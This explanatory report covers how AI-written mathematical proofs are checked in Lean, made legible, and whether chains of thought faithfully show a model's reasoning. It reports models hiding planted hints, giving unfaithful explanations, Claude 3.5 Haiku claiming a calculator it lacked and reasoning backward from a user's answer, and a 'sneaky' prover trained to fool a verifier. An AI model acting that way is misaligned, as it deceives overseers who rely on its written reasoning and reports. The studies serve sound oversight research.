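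Loeffler and Stoll published their paper in July 2025, 16 months before Alpöge announced his proof, so they could not have shaped the definition to fit his argument. Other theorems in Mathlib use the same zeta function, and a wrong definition would probably have made some of them impossible to prove. Sutherland's test with known equivalents of the hypothesis also supports the definition.

Formal Conjectures has served the same purpose for other results. After Alpöge announced that he had settled the Hopf problem, which asks whether the six-dimensional sphere has a certain kind of geometric structure, a formal proof confirmed his result against a statement already in the collection. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof also uses the collection's statement, changing only technical details such as notation. The proof establishes two of the four alternatives in the official wording of the problem. A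 statement written in advance can still be wrong, as the Poincaré example shows, but nobody has adjusted it to suit a particular proof. Lean's public leaderboard for AI formalization enforces this separation by having reviewers approve each problem before comparator checks submitted proofs against it.

A new theorem can get some of this safety by using existing definitions. *More than two thirds of the zeta zeros are simple* (2026) has a Lean version that defines its counts of zeros from Mathlib's zeta function, so a reader has to check the counting but not a new definition of the function. The main theorems also have no hypotheses, because the Lean files prove the known results that the argument needs instead of assuming them.

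The risk of misstatement is greatest when a formal statement is written alongside its proof. GPT-5.6 Sol spent eight days formalizing *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) at its author's request. On the second day it found and repaired gaps that several AI reviews of the prose had missed. But two days after it finished, a comparison with the manuscript showed that two branches of the main theorem still relied on hypotheses that the paper did not assume. The Lean kernel had accepted every step, but the formal theorem was weaker than the paper's. The model had to do further work to remove the hypotheses.

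Listing the axioms would not have revealed this problem, because a hypothesis is part of the statement and `#print axioms` does not show it. In *On the number of elite primes* (2026), all 110 Lean theorems depend only on Lean's standard axioms, yet some assume consequences of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The paper states these assumptions openly.

### LeanSide: checking a prose proof step by step

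A model that can translate a theorem into Lean can also try to translate each step of a prose proof, so that Lean can check the argument as written. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for university students who don't know Lean. Language models split a student's proof into its smallest claims, turn each claim into a Lean statement and try to prove it. Another model then describes the Lean statements in ordinary language without seeing the student's text, so the student can compare the description with what they meant.

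Twenty-three students in a linear algebra course wrote 137 proofs with LeanSide. Experts judged 56 of them fully correct, 57 to have at least one wrong step, and 24 correct but incomplete. LeanSide flagged 11 of the 56 fully correct proofs as wrong and another four as incomplete, so it rejected 27% of them. It very rarely accepted a flawed proof. In one case, it treated a wrong step as a repetition of a known fact and never checked it.

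Most of the verdicts on individual steps were right. LeanSide rejected only 4% of the correct steps that it translated faithfully. But the proofs had about eight steps each, and if each correct step independently had a 4% chance of being rejected, about 28% of correct proofs would contain at least one rejected step. The wrongful rejections came mainly from the prover, which Guo and colleagues had designed for speed and which sometimes failed on valid but unusual steps. Others arose because students left out details that a human reader would fill in, such as the dimensions of a matrix.

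LeanSide mistranslated 2% of the students' correct steps but 18% of their wrong ones. For example, a student might leave out a transpose (an operation that swaps a matrix's rows and columns) and so multiply two matrices whose sizes don't fit. Lean rejects such a statement, so the model revised it until Lean accepted it, which corrected the student's mistake. LeanSide's instructions told the model to preserve errors, but the statement also had to compile. An agent that formalizes its own paper can do the same thing, leaving the paper wrong even though the Lean proof is correct.

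Back-translation caught many of these changes. The students agreed with the experts on 87% of the faithful translations and 83% of the unfaithful ones, so they missed about one unfaithful translation in six.

### A checklist for "verified in Lean"

A reader who doesn't know Lean can ask an author most of these questions.

1. **Which theorem does the Lean proof cover?** OpenAI's October release has a Lean proof in its family of results on the Calderón problem, about working out what is inside an object from electrical measurements on its surface. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) points out that the Lean proof concerns a different theorem from the uniqueness result in its own title.
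2. **Who wrote the formal statement, and when?** A statement that experts vetted before the proof existed is the safest. If the agent wrote both, find out whether anyone independent has compared the statement with the paper.
3. **What does the theorem assume?** Read every hypothesis, including those that a definition contains, and check that the paper assumes the same things.
4. **Which definitions are new?** Each one needs reading, but the rest of the code does not. The Lean files for *The exponent 3/4 for the exceptional sets of the equations K/n=1/x+1/y+1/z* (2026) run to 25,504 lines, but a 122-line file restates the main results for readers.
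5. **What happens at the edges?** Look for subtraction of natural numbers, division, square roots, empty sets and n = 0.
6. **Does anything satisfy the hypotheses?** Ask for an example, preferably one that Lean has checked.
7. **Where do the paper and the Lean version differ?** Small differences are normal, and a careful author lists them. The paper with the 122-line file notes, for instance, that one Lean lemma has a redundant hypothesis and that some variables range over the natural numbers instead of the integers.
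8. **Which checks has someone run?** Even a faithful statement needs the list of axioms, comparator and a second kernel.

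## How can agents be made to write proofs that people can follow?

A theorem can pass every check on that list without anyone understanding why it is true. To make proofs easier to follow, developers have rewarded models for solutions that a much weaker model can check. They have also had models rewrite finished proofs as small blocks, each with its own premises and conclusion. Both methods make errors easier to find, but researchers have tested only the first on people, and only with grade-school problems. Readers can also trust a clearly written proof more than they should.

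### What makes a correct proof hard to follow

AI proofs tend to be long because they rely too much on definitions and basic assumptions. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* compares Thomas Heath's English translation of Euclid's *Elements*, the ancient Greek mathematics textbook, with new proofs of all 465 propositions by three models. The proofs in Heath's translation average 314 words, compared with 375 for GPT-6 Astra, 568 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 702 for Claude Fable 5.1. About 40% of the models' citations were to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13% in the human text.

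To prove that the angles of a convex four-sided figure add up to 360°, a person would cut the figure into two triangles and cite the theorem that the angles of a triangle add up to 180°. A proof from the ground up would prove that theorem again, and the cut, which is the key idea, would be one line among many. Some of the difference is harmless, though, since in about 68% of the Opus proofs the argument followed the human one and differed only in its level of detail.

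Unexplained choices also make proofs hard to follow. A proof that n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 is always a perfect square might begin "let p = n² + 3n" and then show that the expression equals (p + 1)². Every step is valid, but the reader can't see where p came from. It is the product of the outer two numbers, n and n + 3. The product of the inner two is always p + 2, so the expression is p(p + 2) + 1, which equals (p + 1)². A reader who knows this can also find new results. If the four numbers are 2 apart, the two products differ by 8, and adding 16 gives a square, as in 1 × 3 × 5 × 7 + 16 = 11².

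According to Jiang and colleagues, the mathematician Timothy Gowers stresses that human authors also commonly leave the steps that led to a discovery out of the finished proof. Tao adds that AI texts often fail to relate a result to earlier work, or to give the overview readers need to decide whether the argument is worth their time.

These problems get worse as proofs get longer. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) cites Tao's observation that agents rarely work out on their own how to reorganize a long proof to make it readable. In September 2026 mathematicians began reading an AI proof about "blowup", in which the solution of an equation becomes infinite. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports that the proof's first readers had to decipher the write-ups. Gowers regards such write-ups as a temporary annoyance, and Scott Armstrong,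 another mathematician, expects people to understand the proof within weeks.

### Training against a weaker reader

Rewarding a model only for right answers can make its solutions harder to follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on grade-school math problems. Its solutions grew longer because it solved each question in several ways, and later in training they became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people paid to judge solutions within 45 seconds each made nearly twice as many errors on the highly trained model's solutions as on those of a less trained one.

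To prevent this, Kirchner and colleagues used a prover-verifier game, an idea that Cem Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021. The prover is a large model that writes solutions. The verifier is a small model, with about a thousandth of the prover's training computation, that scores how likely each solution is to be correct. Training alternates between two phases:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
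2. The prover learns by reinforcement learning in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.

The sneaky solutions from one round become training examples for the next verifier, so a trick that fooled one verifier stops working on the next. The team wanted a verifier that accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions (completeness) and rejects every incorrect one, however the prover disguises it (soundness), but training only approximates both properties.

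The reward depends on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role.

| Verifier's score | Helpful, correct | Helpful, wrong | Sneaky, correct | Sneaky, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above average | +V′ | −V′ | −V′ | +V′ |
| Average or below | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A helpful prover loses a point for a correct solution that the verifier rates as less convincing than the prover's other attempts. This penalty pushes the prover to write solutions that a weak reader can check.

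One of OpenAI's examples shows how the sneaky prover's mistakes changed. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover got Shawna's age right but then wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. By the third round its arithmetic was right, but it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. A reader who checks only the calculations would miss this mistake.

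After several rounds, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as they had judged the model's solutions before reinforcement learning, and the helpful prover solved many more problems. However, it gained only about half as much accuracy as the model trained on answers alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Training became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool, and the solutions were hard to read.

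Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided the legibility tax by training a solver to get right answers, then training a translator to rewrite each solution in a form that a small verifier could check, without changing the answer. On grade-school problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, while a prover trained in the ordinary prover-verifier game reached only 22.3%. Some of that gap may exist because the ordinary prover could not reason before writing its solution. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. The translator also works from a finished solution, so its text may not show how the solver found the answer.

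*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that researchers have mainly used these games in training, and seldom to check a model's answers as it gives them. An exception is *Self-Proving Models* by Amit and colleagues (2025), in which a fixed program questions the model about each answer and must be able to reject wrong answers from any prover. A trained verifier offers no such guarantee, because its training covers only the tricks that one sneaky prover found.

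### Splitting a proof into blocks

Agents can also make a proof easier to check after they have written it. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a model rewrite a prose proof as separate blocks, each with premises, a conclusion and a short proof in ordinary language. Every assumption is explicit, as in Lean, but the definitions don't have to be in a formal library.

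Take the theorem that if n is odd, n³ − n is a multiple of 24. Since n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1), an author might offer this proof:

| Block | Premises | Conclusion | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | n is odd | n³ − n is a multiple of 4 | n − 1 and n + 1 are both even |
| B | n is a whole number | n³ − n is a multiple of 6 | Of three consecutive numbers, at least one is even and one is a multiple of 3 |
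| C | A and B | n³ − n is a multiple of 24 | 4 × 6 = 24 |

The theorem is true, and blocks A and B are right. If the proof were in flowing prose, a reader might accept the last step because the conclusion is correct. The gap is easier to see in block C, because 12 is a multiple of both 4 and 6 but not of 24. The author can repair the proof by strengthening block A. Since n − 1 and n + 1 are consecutive even numbers, one of them is a multiple of 4, so their product is a multiple of 8. A multiple of both 8 and 3 is a multiple of 24.

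An AI verifier reads each block separately and assumes that the blocks that block cites are right. It also checks that the premises of a cited block hold before the proof uses its conclusion. Blocks may not depend on one another in a circle. In another call, the model then decides which objections are serious. The system can repeat the process several times and reject the proof if any run rejects it.

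In one solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, this method caught a step that used a stronger claim than the solution had proved. The solution had shown that a certain set cannot contain both a number and its negative. It later treated this as showing that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign, which does not follow, since the set could contain 1 and −2.

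Barkallah and colleagues compared this method with an AI verifier that read the original proof, using the same model for both. One test used 16 proofs from the June round of First Proof on which the referees agreed. Thirteen were flawed, with 24 errors in total. In a single run, GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors when it checked blocks and 54% when it read the original proofs, a difference of about three errors. With either method, about a quarter of the errors the verifier reported did not match anything in the referees' reports. The test is small, and it leaves out the proofs that divided the referees, which are probably the hardest to judge.

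Another test contains 100 mathematics papers, with 109 errors that the authors later acknowledged. Checking the papers block by block found more of these errors than reading each paper whole, and raised fewer false alarms. Even after eight runs with a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, both methods missed roughly 40% of the errors. Some apparent false alarms may have been real mistakes that the authors never reported.

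On 200 AI-written competition proofs, the verifier also did better when it read all the blocks at once than when it read the original text, so part of the gain comes from the rewriting. But a model that rewrites a proof may fix a mistake without flagging the change, as LeanSide did with students' proofs. To prevent this, the system can compare the blocks with the original and correct any differences.

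### Measuring quality beyond correctness

Developers can't tell whether their agents are writing better proofs unless they can measure more than correctness. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, present ProofRank, a benchmark of 382 competition problems. It compares models on five criteria:

- **Conciseness** is how little of the text another model can cut without changing the argument.
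- **Computational ease** is how well the proof avoids long calculations and case checks.
- **Cognitive simplicity** is how easy the techniques and the connections between steps are to follow.
- **Diversity** is how many different methods the model uses across several attempts at a problem.
- **Adaptivity** is how often the model succeeds when asked to use a particular method.

For the first three criteria, AI judges compare two models' correct solutions to the same problem, and a statistical model turns the results into ratings. A model rated 400 points above another should win about 73% of their comparisons. The table shows five of the models.

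| Model | Correct | Conciseness | Computational ease | Cognitive simplicity | Diversity | Adaptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.4% | 1944 | 1609 | 1256 | 1135 | 1619 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.0% | 1973 | 1636 | 1306 | 1246 | 1431 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.7% | 165 | 1027 | 1169 | 1287 | 1264 |
| GLM-5 | 49.1% | 850 | 829 | 1182 | 1132 | 1139 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 29.3% | 1051 | 1414 | 1215 | 1175 | 1011 |

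The models differ most in conciseness. Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions were on average 3.5 times as long as they needed to be, because it restated the goal, explained each step at length and repeated the result at the end. The models differ least in cognitive simplicity, where the highest-rated model would win only 65% of comparisons with the lowest-rated. Accuracy is only weakly related to every criterion except adaptivity, which requires correct solutions.

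Asking models for a different style works, but it can make them less accurate. When Petrov and colleagues strongly urged models to be brief, the median model's accuracy fell by 10.9 percentage points and the worst-affected model's by 31.7. The models had skipped difficult steps or stated them without proof. A milder request achieved more than half of the gain in conciseness with half the loss of accuracy.

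These ratings describe style but don't show which style is best, because a short proof may suit an expert and confuse a student. ProofRank also doesn't measure whether people understand the proofs, since readers don't have to answer questions about them.

### Tools for the reader

Some tools help people find their way through a proof that is already written. A blueprint, which people use mostly to plan Lean projects, lists a proof's definitions and lemmas in ordinary language and graphs which depend on which, so a reader can start at the main theorem and trace the lemmas behind it. For the example above, the graph would have arrows from blocks A and B to block C. Kevin Buzzard and Richard Taylor wrote a blueprint in 2024 for a Lean proof of Fermat's last theorem.

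The graph shows what a step depends on, but not why anyone would think of it. *An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility* (2026) makes a similar point about prose that a program generates from a formal proof. Such prose still serves to certify the theorem rather than explain it, because a good explanation depends on the audience and the surrounding mathematics, and the formal proof contains neither.

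Readers may also need to know what changed when an agent rewrote a proof. Lean can confirm that both versions prove the theorem, but not that they use the same argument. *PROOFDIFF* (Tsafrir, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that maps each proof's claims and steps, links them to the text, and proposes matches between the two maps. People can then correct the maps and the matches.

In one test, a model had condensed a detailed proof of the mean value theorem, a basic result in calculus, and ProofDiff matched six parts of the long version with a single paragraph of the short one. In another, two proofs of the same inequality used different methods. With weak matches hidden, ProofDiff correctly paired only the shared definition and the theorem itself. The tool was tested on only four pairs of proofs, all short and AI-written, and only its developers assessed the matches. ProofDiff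 does not check whether either proof is correct.

A reader can also test a proof on examples. *Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) links each step of a written proof to a Lean version that can run on particular numbers. One example is the theorem that x² − 1 is never prime when x is a whole number above 2. If the reader moves a slider to x = 2, x² − 1 becomes 3, which is prime, and the interface marks the steps that fail.

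Sixteen computer science students studied one set of proofs with this tool and another with the written text and a Gemini chatbot. They then answered questions from memory, scoring an average of 2.59 out of 3 with the tool and 1.67 with the chatbot. They were no better with the tool at putting the steps of a proof in order. The proofs were simple ones about numbers. An earlier aid called e-Proofs, which students also liked, did not improve their measured understanding.

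### Better checking or more trust?

People find errors more easily when they can see a solution's structure. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, asked 125 students to judge ten solutions each to grade-school problems. Those who saw plain text judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly, and those who saw the same steps as an interactive graph judged 85.6% correctly. But nine of every ten solutions contained an error, so marking every solution wrong would have scored 90%. Stronger evidence is that students who saw the graph named the faulty step correctly 85.2% of the time, compared with 66.1% for those who saw text.

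Explanations can also raise trust without improving judgement. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people used a model to answer factual questions. When the model explained its answers, people relied on them more, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources or the explanation contradicted itself. If readers of proofs behave the same way, they will be more likely to accept a flawed proof when the agent's writing hides its contradictions.

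In the prover-verifier game, training made the helpful prover's solutions easier to judge, but the judges caught fewer of the sneaky prover's mistakes in later rounds. The second result is weak evidence because it comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

AI graders can also mistake polish for rigor. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a grader built on OpenAI's o3 gave too much credit to a Gemini solution that had an elaborate framework but never proved that certain paths do not cross, which the argument needed. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) suggests, without testing this, that graders gave one model high marks because its solutions were simple and gave others low marks because theirs were chaotic.

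Wrong proofs often look simpler than right ones because they leave out the hard part. When Petrov and colleagues stopped filtering out incorrect solutions, the five most accurate models lost rating points in 18 of 20 cases, while most of the weaker models gained. A developer who rewards readability without checking correctness would therefore reward some models for incorrect proofs.

Stating a proof's premises and showing which steps depend on which gives a checker something specific to test. Making the prose more fluent adds nothing to test and can hide which steps were difficult. None of these experiments had expert referees judge the same research proof in a plain version and a structured one, so it isn't known how much structure would help them.

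## Does the written reasoning show how the model reached its result?

The written reasoning shows only part of how the model reached its result. A proof that people can follow may show nothing about how the model found it. The model's working notes show more, but they often leave out things that decided the result. When researchers planted the answer in a question, two leading models of 2025 acknowledged it only about 25% and 39% of the time. Written reasoning probably shows more in long proofs than in short questions, because a model has to write down at least some of the work. Researchers can also look inside the network, but they have explained only addition and other short calculations there, not proofs.

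### What outsiders get to read

A model working on a hard problem first writes a chain of thought, the text it produces before its final answer. This text can include dozens of failed ideas. The model then writes the proof, which needs only the steps that establish the theorem. OpenAI publishes the proofs but has released only shortened accounts of some of the chains of thought, keeping the raw versions private.

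In May 2026, OpenAI released its disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture with an abridged version of the model's chain of thought. The outside mathematicians who checked the proof and wrote a companion paper also saw only an edited version, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Willison points out that a language model wrote the narrations that came with August's ten theorems, using reasoning that OpenAI did not publish to reconstruct how each proof came together.

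The October release included ten summaries of the model's reasoning. The Free Press Journal reports that they are abridged and cover ten families of results, which leaves 362 families without one. An advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI companies to disclose the model's name and the prompts. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI disclosed neither, and that other researchers cannot reproduce the model's reasoning because they have no access to the model.

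A summary of a model's chain of thought can mislead because the chain misrepresents what drove the model or because the summary misrepresents the chain. Suppose a model tries a formula on twenty cases, guesses the pattern, and only then finds an argument for it. A summary that begins with the argument would present the mathematics correctly but misrepresent how the model found the result, and only someone with the raw chain could notice.

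### What faithfulness requires

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) breaks faithfulness into four conditions. In its example, a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with shorter sides of 5 and 12 cm. The model writes that the longest side is √(25 + 144) = 13 cm, adds the three sides and answers 30 cm.

- **Causal relevance.** Each step has to matter. If the model still answers 30 after somebody replaces a step with its opposite, that step had no influence on the answer.
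- **Causal dependence.** The answer has to come from the written steps. Suppose the question also contains the false remark "5 + 12 + 13 = 32", and the model copies 32 into its last step without mentioning the remark. Then the remark decided the answer, not the reasoning.
- **Completeness.** The chain has to include everything that was critical. If the model writes that the longest side is 16 and then uses 13 in the sum, it corrected the error somewhere outside the text.
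- **Soundness.** The steps should follow the rules of good reasoning. Barez and colleagues don't insist on this condition, because a model can reason badly and report it accurately, like the pupil who cancelled the sixes.

The written reasoning has to identify the causes that mattered and correctly describe how they led to the answer, but it doesn't have to record every operation in the network.

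Many researchers assume that it does. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers that use chains of thought. In 217 of them, a central claim depended on the chain accurately describing the model's reasoning. GPT-4o read only excerpts, so the count is an estimate.

### Planting a hint

The simplest test is to add something to the prompt that sways the model and check whether its written reasoning mentions it. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice prompts in which the right answer to every example question was in the same place. On new questions, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that place, which lowered their accuracy by as much as 36%. Their explanations almost never mentioned the position and defended whatever answer the models had picked.

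In a 2025 Anthropic study, Chen and colleagues put an explicit answer, such as "the answer is C", into the question as a hint. Models usually chose that answer, although they would often have chosen another without the hint. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. A supervisor relying on Claude's written reasoning to detect the hint would therefore have missed it in about three cases out of four.

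These rates may overstate the problem, a warning that Barez and colleagues cite from Zaman and Srivastava. For example, a model might use a hint only to recheck a sum, then report the sum but not the hint. In that case, the reported sum did determine the answer. Models trained to reason at length also seem to do better than others. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which three such models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but the comparison covered only one multiple-choice test and one kind of hint, which plays on a model's tendency to agree with the user.

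Every request for a proof contains a hint of this sort, because it tells the model what the conclusion has to be. Working backwards from a conclusion is a normal way to find a proof, and it does no harm if every step is valid. But the model may write a step because the conclusion needs it, and then present it as derived. Such a step would look much like the nonexistent "standard arguments" in some of the rejected First Proof answers, although nobody has shown that those gaps arose in this way.

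### Cutting and corrupting the chain

Other tests change the chain itself. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists four that Lanham and colleagues developed:

1. **Early answering.** The model answers without any reasoning. If the answer is the same, it may not have needed the chain.
2. **Adding mistakes.** The researcher inserts an error, such as a longest side of 15 instead of 13. If the model relies on the chain, the perimeter should change to 32.
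3. **Paraphrasing.** The researcher rewords the chain but keeps its meaning. If the answer changes, the model was relying on something in the wording that a human reader would not see.
4. **Filler tokens.** The researcher replaces the reasoning with meaningless text. If the answer survives, the model did not need what the reasoning said.

Jia and Mu (2026) ran a larger version of the second test in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took chains that had led to a right answer, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google.

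| Type of question | Answered correctly at first | Followed the planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Factual knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The harder the questions were for the model, the more its answer depended on the written reasoning. The comparison in the table is not quite fair, because the errors were changed numbers or operations in the mathematics problems and false statements elsewhere. Jia and Mu therefore swapped the error types and found that the difficulty of the task mattered far more than the type of error. False statements misled the model in only 6.5% of the grade-school problems, while changed numbers misled it in 64.5% of a set of hard arithmetic problems.

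The result is less clear when the model does not follow the error. The model may have ignored the step, which would mean its answer did not depend on the written reasoning, or noticed the mistake and corrected it, as it should. An AI judge sorted these cases, but the share it counted as silently ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across four versions of its prompt. A small model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 followed planted errors consistently less often, so for models like this one, not following an error is weak evidence that they don't use their written reasoning.

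A planted error is also a fair imitation of the errors agents can meet in practice, because they often read claims that another model wrote. If the pattern holds for stronger models, a false lemma in a shared library will do the most damage on the hardest problems, where the agent is least able to work out the truth on its own.

### Handing the chain to another model

If a chain of thought contains the reasoning, another model should be able to continue it from partway through. *Reasoning Relay* (Lu, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 5,000 competition problems. A stronger model wrote a full solution, and a program cut it at three points: early, middle and late. The program chose these points by how predictable the stronger model's words were to that model, not by length. A weaker model then finished the solution.

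| First model (accuracy with its whole chain) | Model that finishes | Early cut | Middle cut | Late cut | Finisher working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B (68.1%) | Gemma-3-1B | 41.8% | 49.9% | 55.3% | 36.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B (68.1%) | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 53.2% | 63.8% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B (60.8%) | Gemma-3-1B | 36.2% | 38.5% | 42.0% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B (60.8%) | Llama-3.1-8B | 42.2% | 46.3% | 50.1% | 47.8% |

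Lu and colleagues conclude that mixed chains, which one model starts and another continues, often preserve accuracy and sometimes improve it. The mixed chains were more accurate than the weaker model alone in eight of the twelve cases, so the text carries reasoning that another model can use. But none of the twelve matched the accuracy of the model that started the chain, and an early handover made Llama-3.1-8B slightly less accurate than it was on its own.

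The shortfall may arise because the weaker model isn't good enough to finish, or because the first model relied on something that its text does not spell out. The experiment can't separate these causes. A better test would have a model of equal strength but different design finish the chains, since it would fail only if something was missing. Even if that model did as well as the first, this would show only that another model can use the text, not that the text records what led the first model to its result.

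### Does hard work have to be written down?

Researchers have reason to expect the written reasoning behind long proofs to show more of how the model reached its result. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the calculation for each token passes once through a fixed number of layers (42 in Gemma-2-9B). If a task needs more successive steps than the layers can perform, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. For example, under the Collatz rule, the number 27 takes 111 steps to reach 1, and each step needs the result of the one before. A model with 42 layers that has to work this out must write some of the numbers down, unless a layer can do several steps at once. A research proof requires far more work.

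Jia and Mu's results fit this argument, since the written steps mattered most on questions that were hard for the model. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports an experiment that also fits it. The experiment copied the network's internal state at single points in a chain into a run in which the model had to answer at once. This produced the right answer for an average of 17% of the points with Llama 3.1 8B and 28% with Qwen 2.5 7B. The state at a single point therefore usually did not hold the whole solution in a form the model could use.

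But a model can reach the answer without relying on its written work if it knows a shortcut. The number 27 is a popular example in discussions of the Collatz problem, so a model may remember that it takes 111 steps to reach 1 and write plausible working around that answer. In 2025 Arcuschin and colleagues found something similar on problems from the Putnam contest. Barez and colleagues report that models occasionally made nonsensical simplifications or leaps and still reached the right answer, without acknowledging the error. Models also wrote down a wrong intermediate value and later used the right one without mentioning the correction.

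*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) reproduced the effect in models trained from scratch on artificial arithmetic. For some starting numbers, the final result was very likely to be zero regardless of the intermediate steps, and the models skipped their own intermediate steps more often on those problems. An open problem leaves less room for this kind of shortcut because there is no published solution to remember. However, some Erdős problems thought to be open turned out to have forgotten published solutions.

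The argument also applies only to the steps in a proof, not to why the model chose them. In the perfect-square proof, a model might choose the unexplained opening "let p = n² + 3n" because it has seen similar substitutions or because it tried the product of the outer numbers within its layers. It can make that choice in one or a few tokens, so the chain of thought need not contain the reason.

Written reasoning can also be hard to read. Training one model with rewards for correct answers made its solutions largely unintelligible, and a model trained on judgements of its steps may learn to write whatever the judge approves. An agent's work may be spread over the chains of thought of dozens of subagents, and the one that writes the paper sees only the others' reports.

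How hard a problem is also depends on the model. A stronger model may need only one line for a problem that forces a small model to write out twenty steps, so chains on the same problem could become less informative as models improve. The experiments that support the argument used small models and short questions. They make it likely that the chain behind a long proof contains the main intermediate results, but they provide no evidence that it explains why the model looked for those results.

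### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

To find out what happened without relying on the text, researchers have to study the network, including its activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes each token. Individual activations are hard to interpret, so Anthropic's researchers trained a second network to break the activations down into features that each respond to something recognizable, such as a number ending in 9. They then drew a graph of which features had pushed the model towards a particular word.

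One of their studies, published in 2025 on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku works out 36 + 59. The network follows two paths at the same time:

- **Size.** Features for adding something near 57 lead to a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60". This leads to a feature for "the sum is near 92".
- **Last digit.** A feature for a number that ends in 9 leads to a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". This leads to "the sum ends in 5".

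The model needs both paths to get the answer, 95, which is the number ending in 5 closest to the estimate of 92. Any estimate from 91 to 99 would give the same result.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. The graph contained the same two paths as before and no carrying, so the explanation was legible and mathematically correct but unfaithful. The researchers attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while its way of adding emerged separately from training on the answers.

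The researchers also tested the role of the last-digit feature. The same feature was active when the model completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volumes count from 1959, so volume 36 is from 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the model's prediction changed to 1998, as it should if the feature supplies the last digit.

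The same method can sometimes tell a faithful chain from an unfaithful one. Asked for the square root of 0.64, the model did compute the square root of 64. Another problem required it to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it could not compute that cosine. In one version it claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph contained no sign of any calculation. In another version the user said he had worked out the whole problem by hand and got 4, so the model divided 4 by 5 and reported 0.8 as the cosine.

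When the researchers suggested other answers, the chain of thought ended at the number they suggested. On the square root problem, the model reached the right answer whatever they suggested. The graph is stronger evidence than the hint tests because it shows the backward step itself. But the researchers had guessed beforehand what they would find, and the graph did not show why the model used the hint at all.

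### Rival accounts of addition

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes addition quite differently in three other models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that these models represent a number by its position on several circles, like clock faces with 2, 5, 10 and 100 places, together with a line for its size. A circle combined with a line makes a helix. To add two numbers, the model rotates one position by the other.

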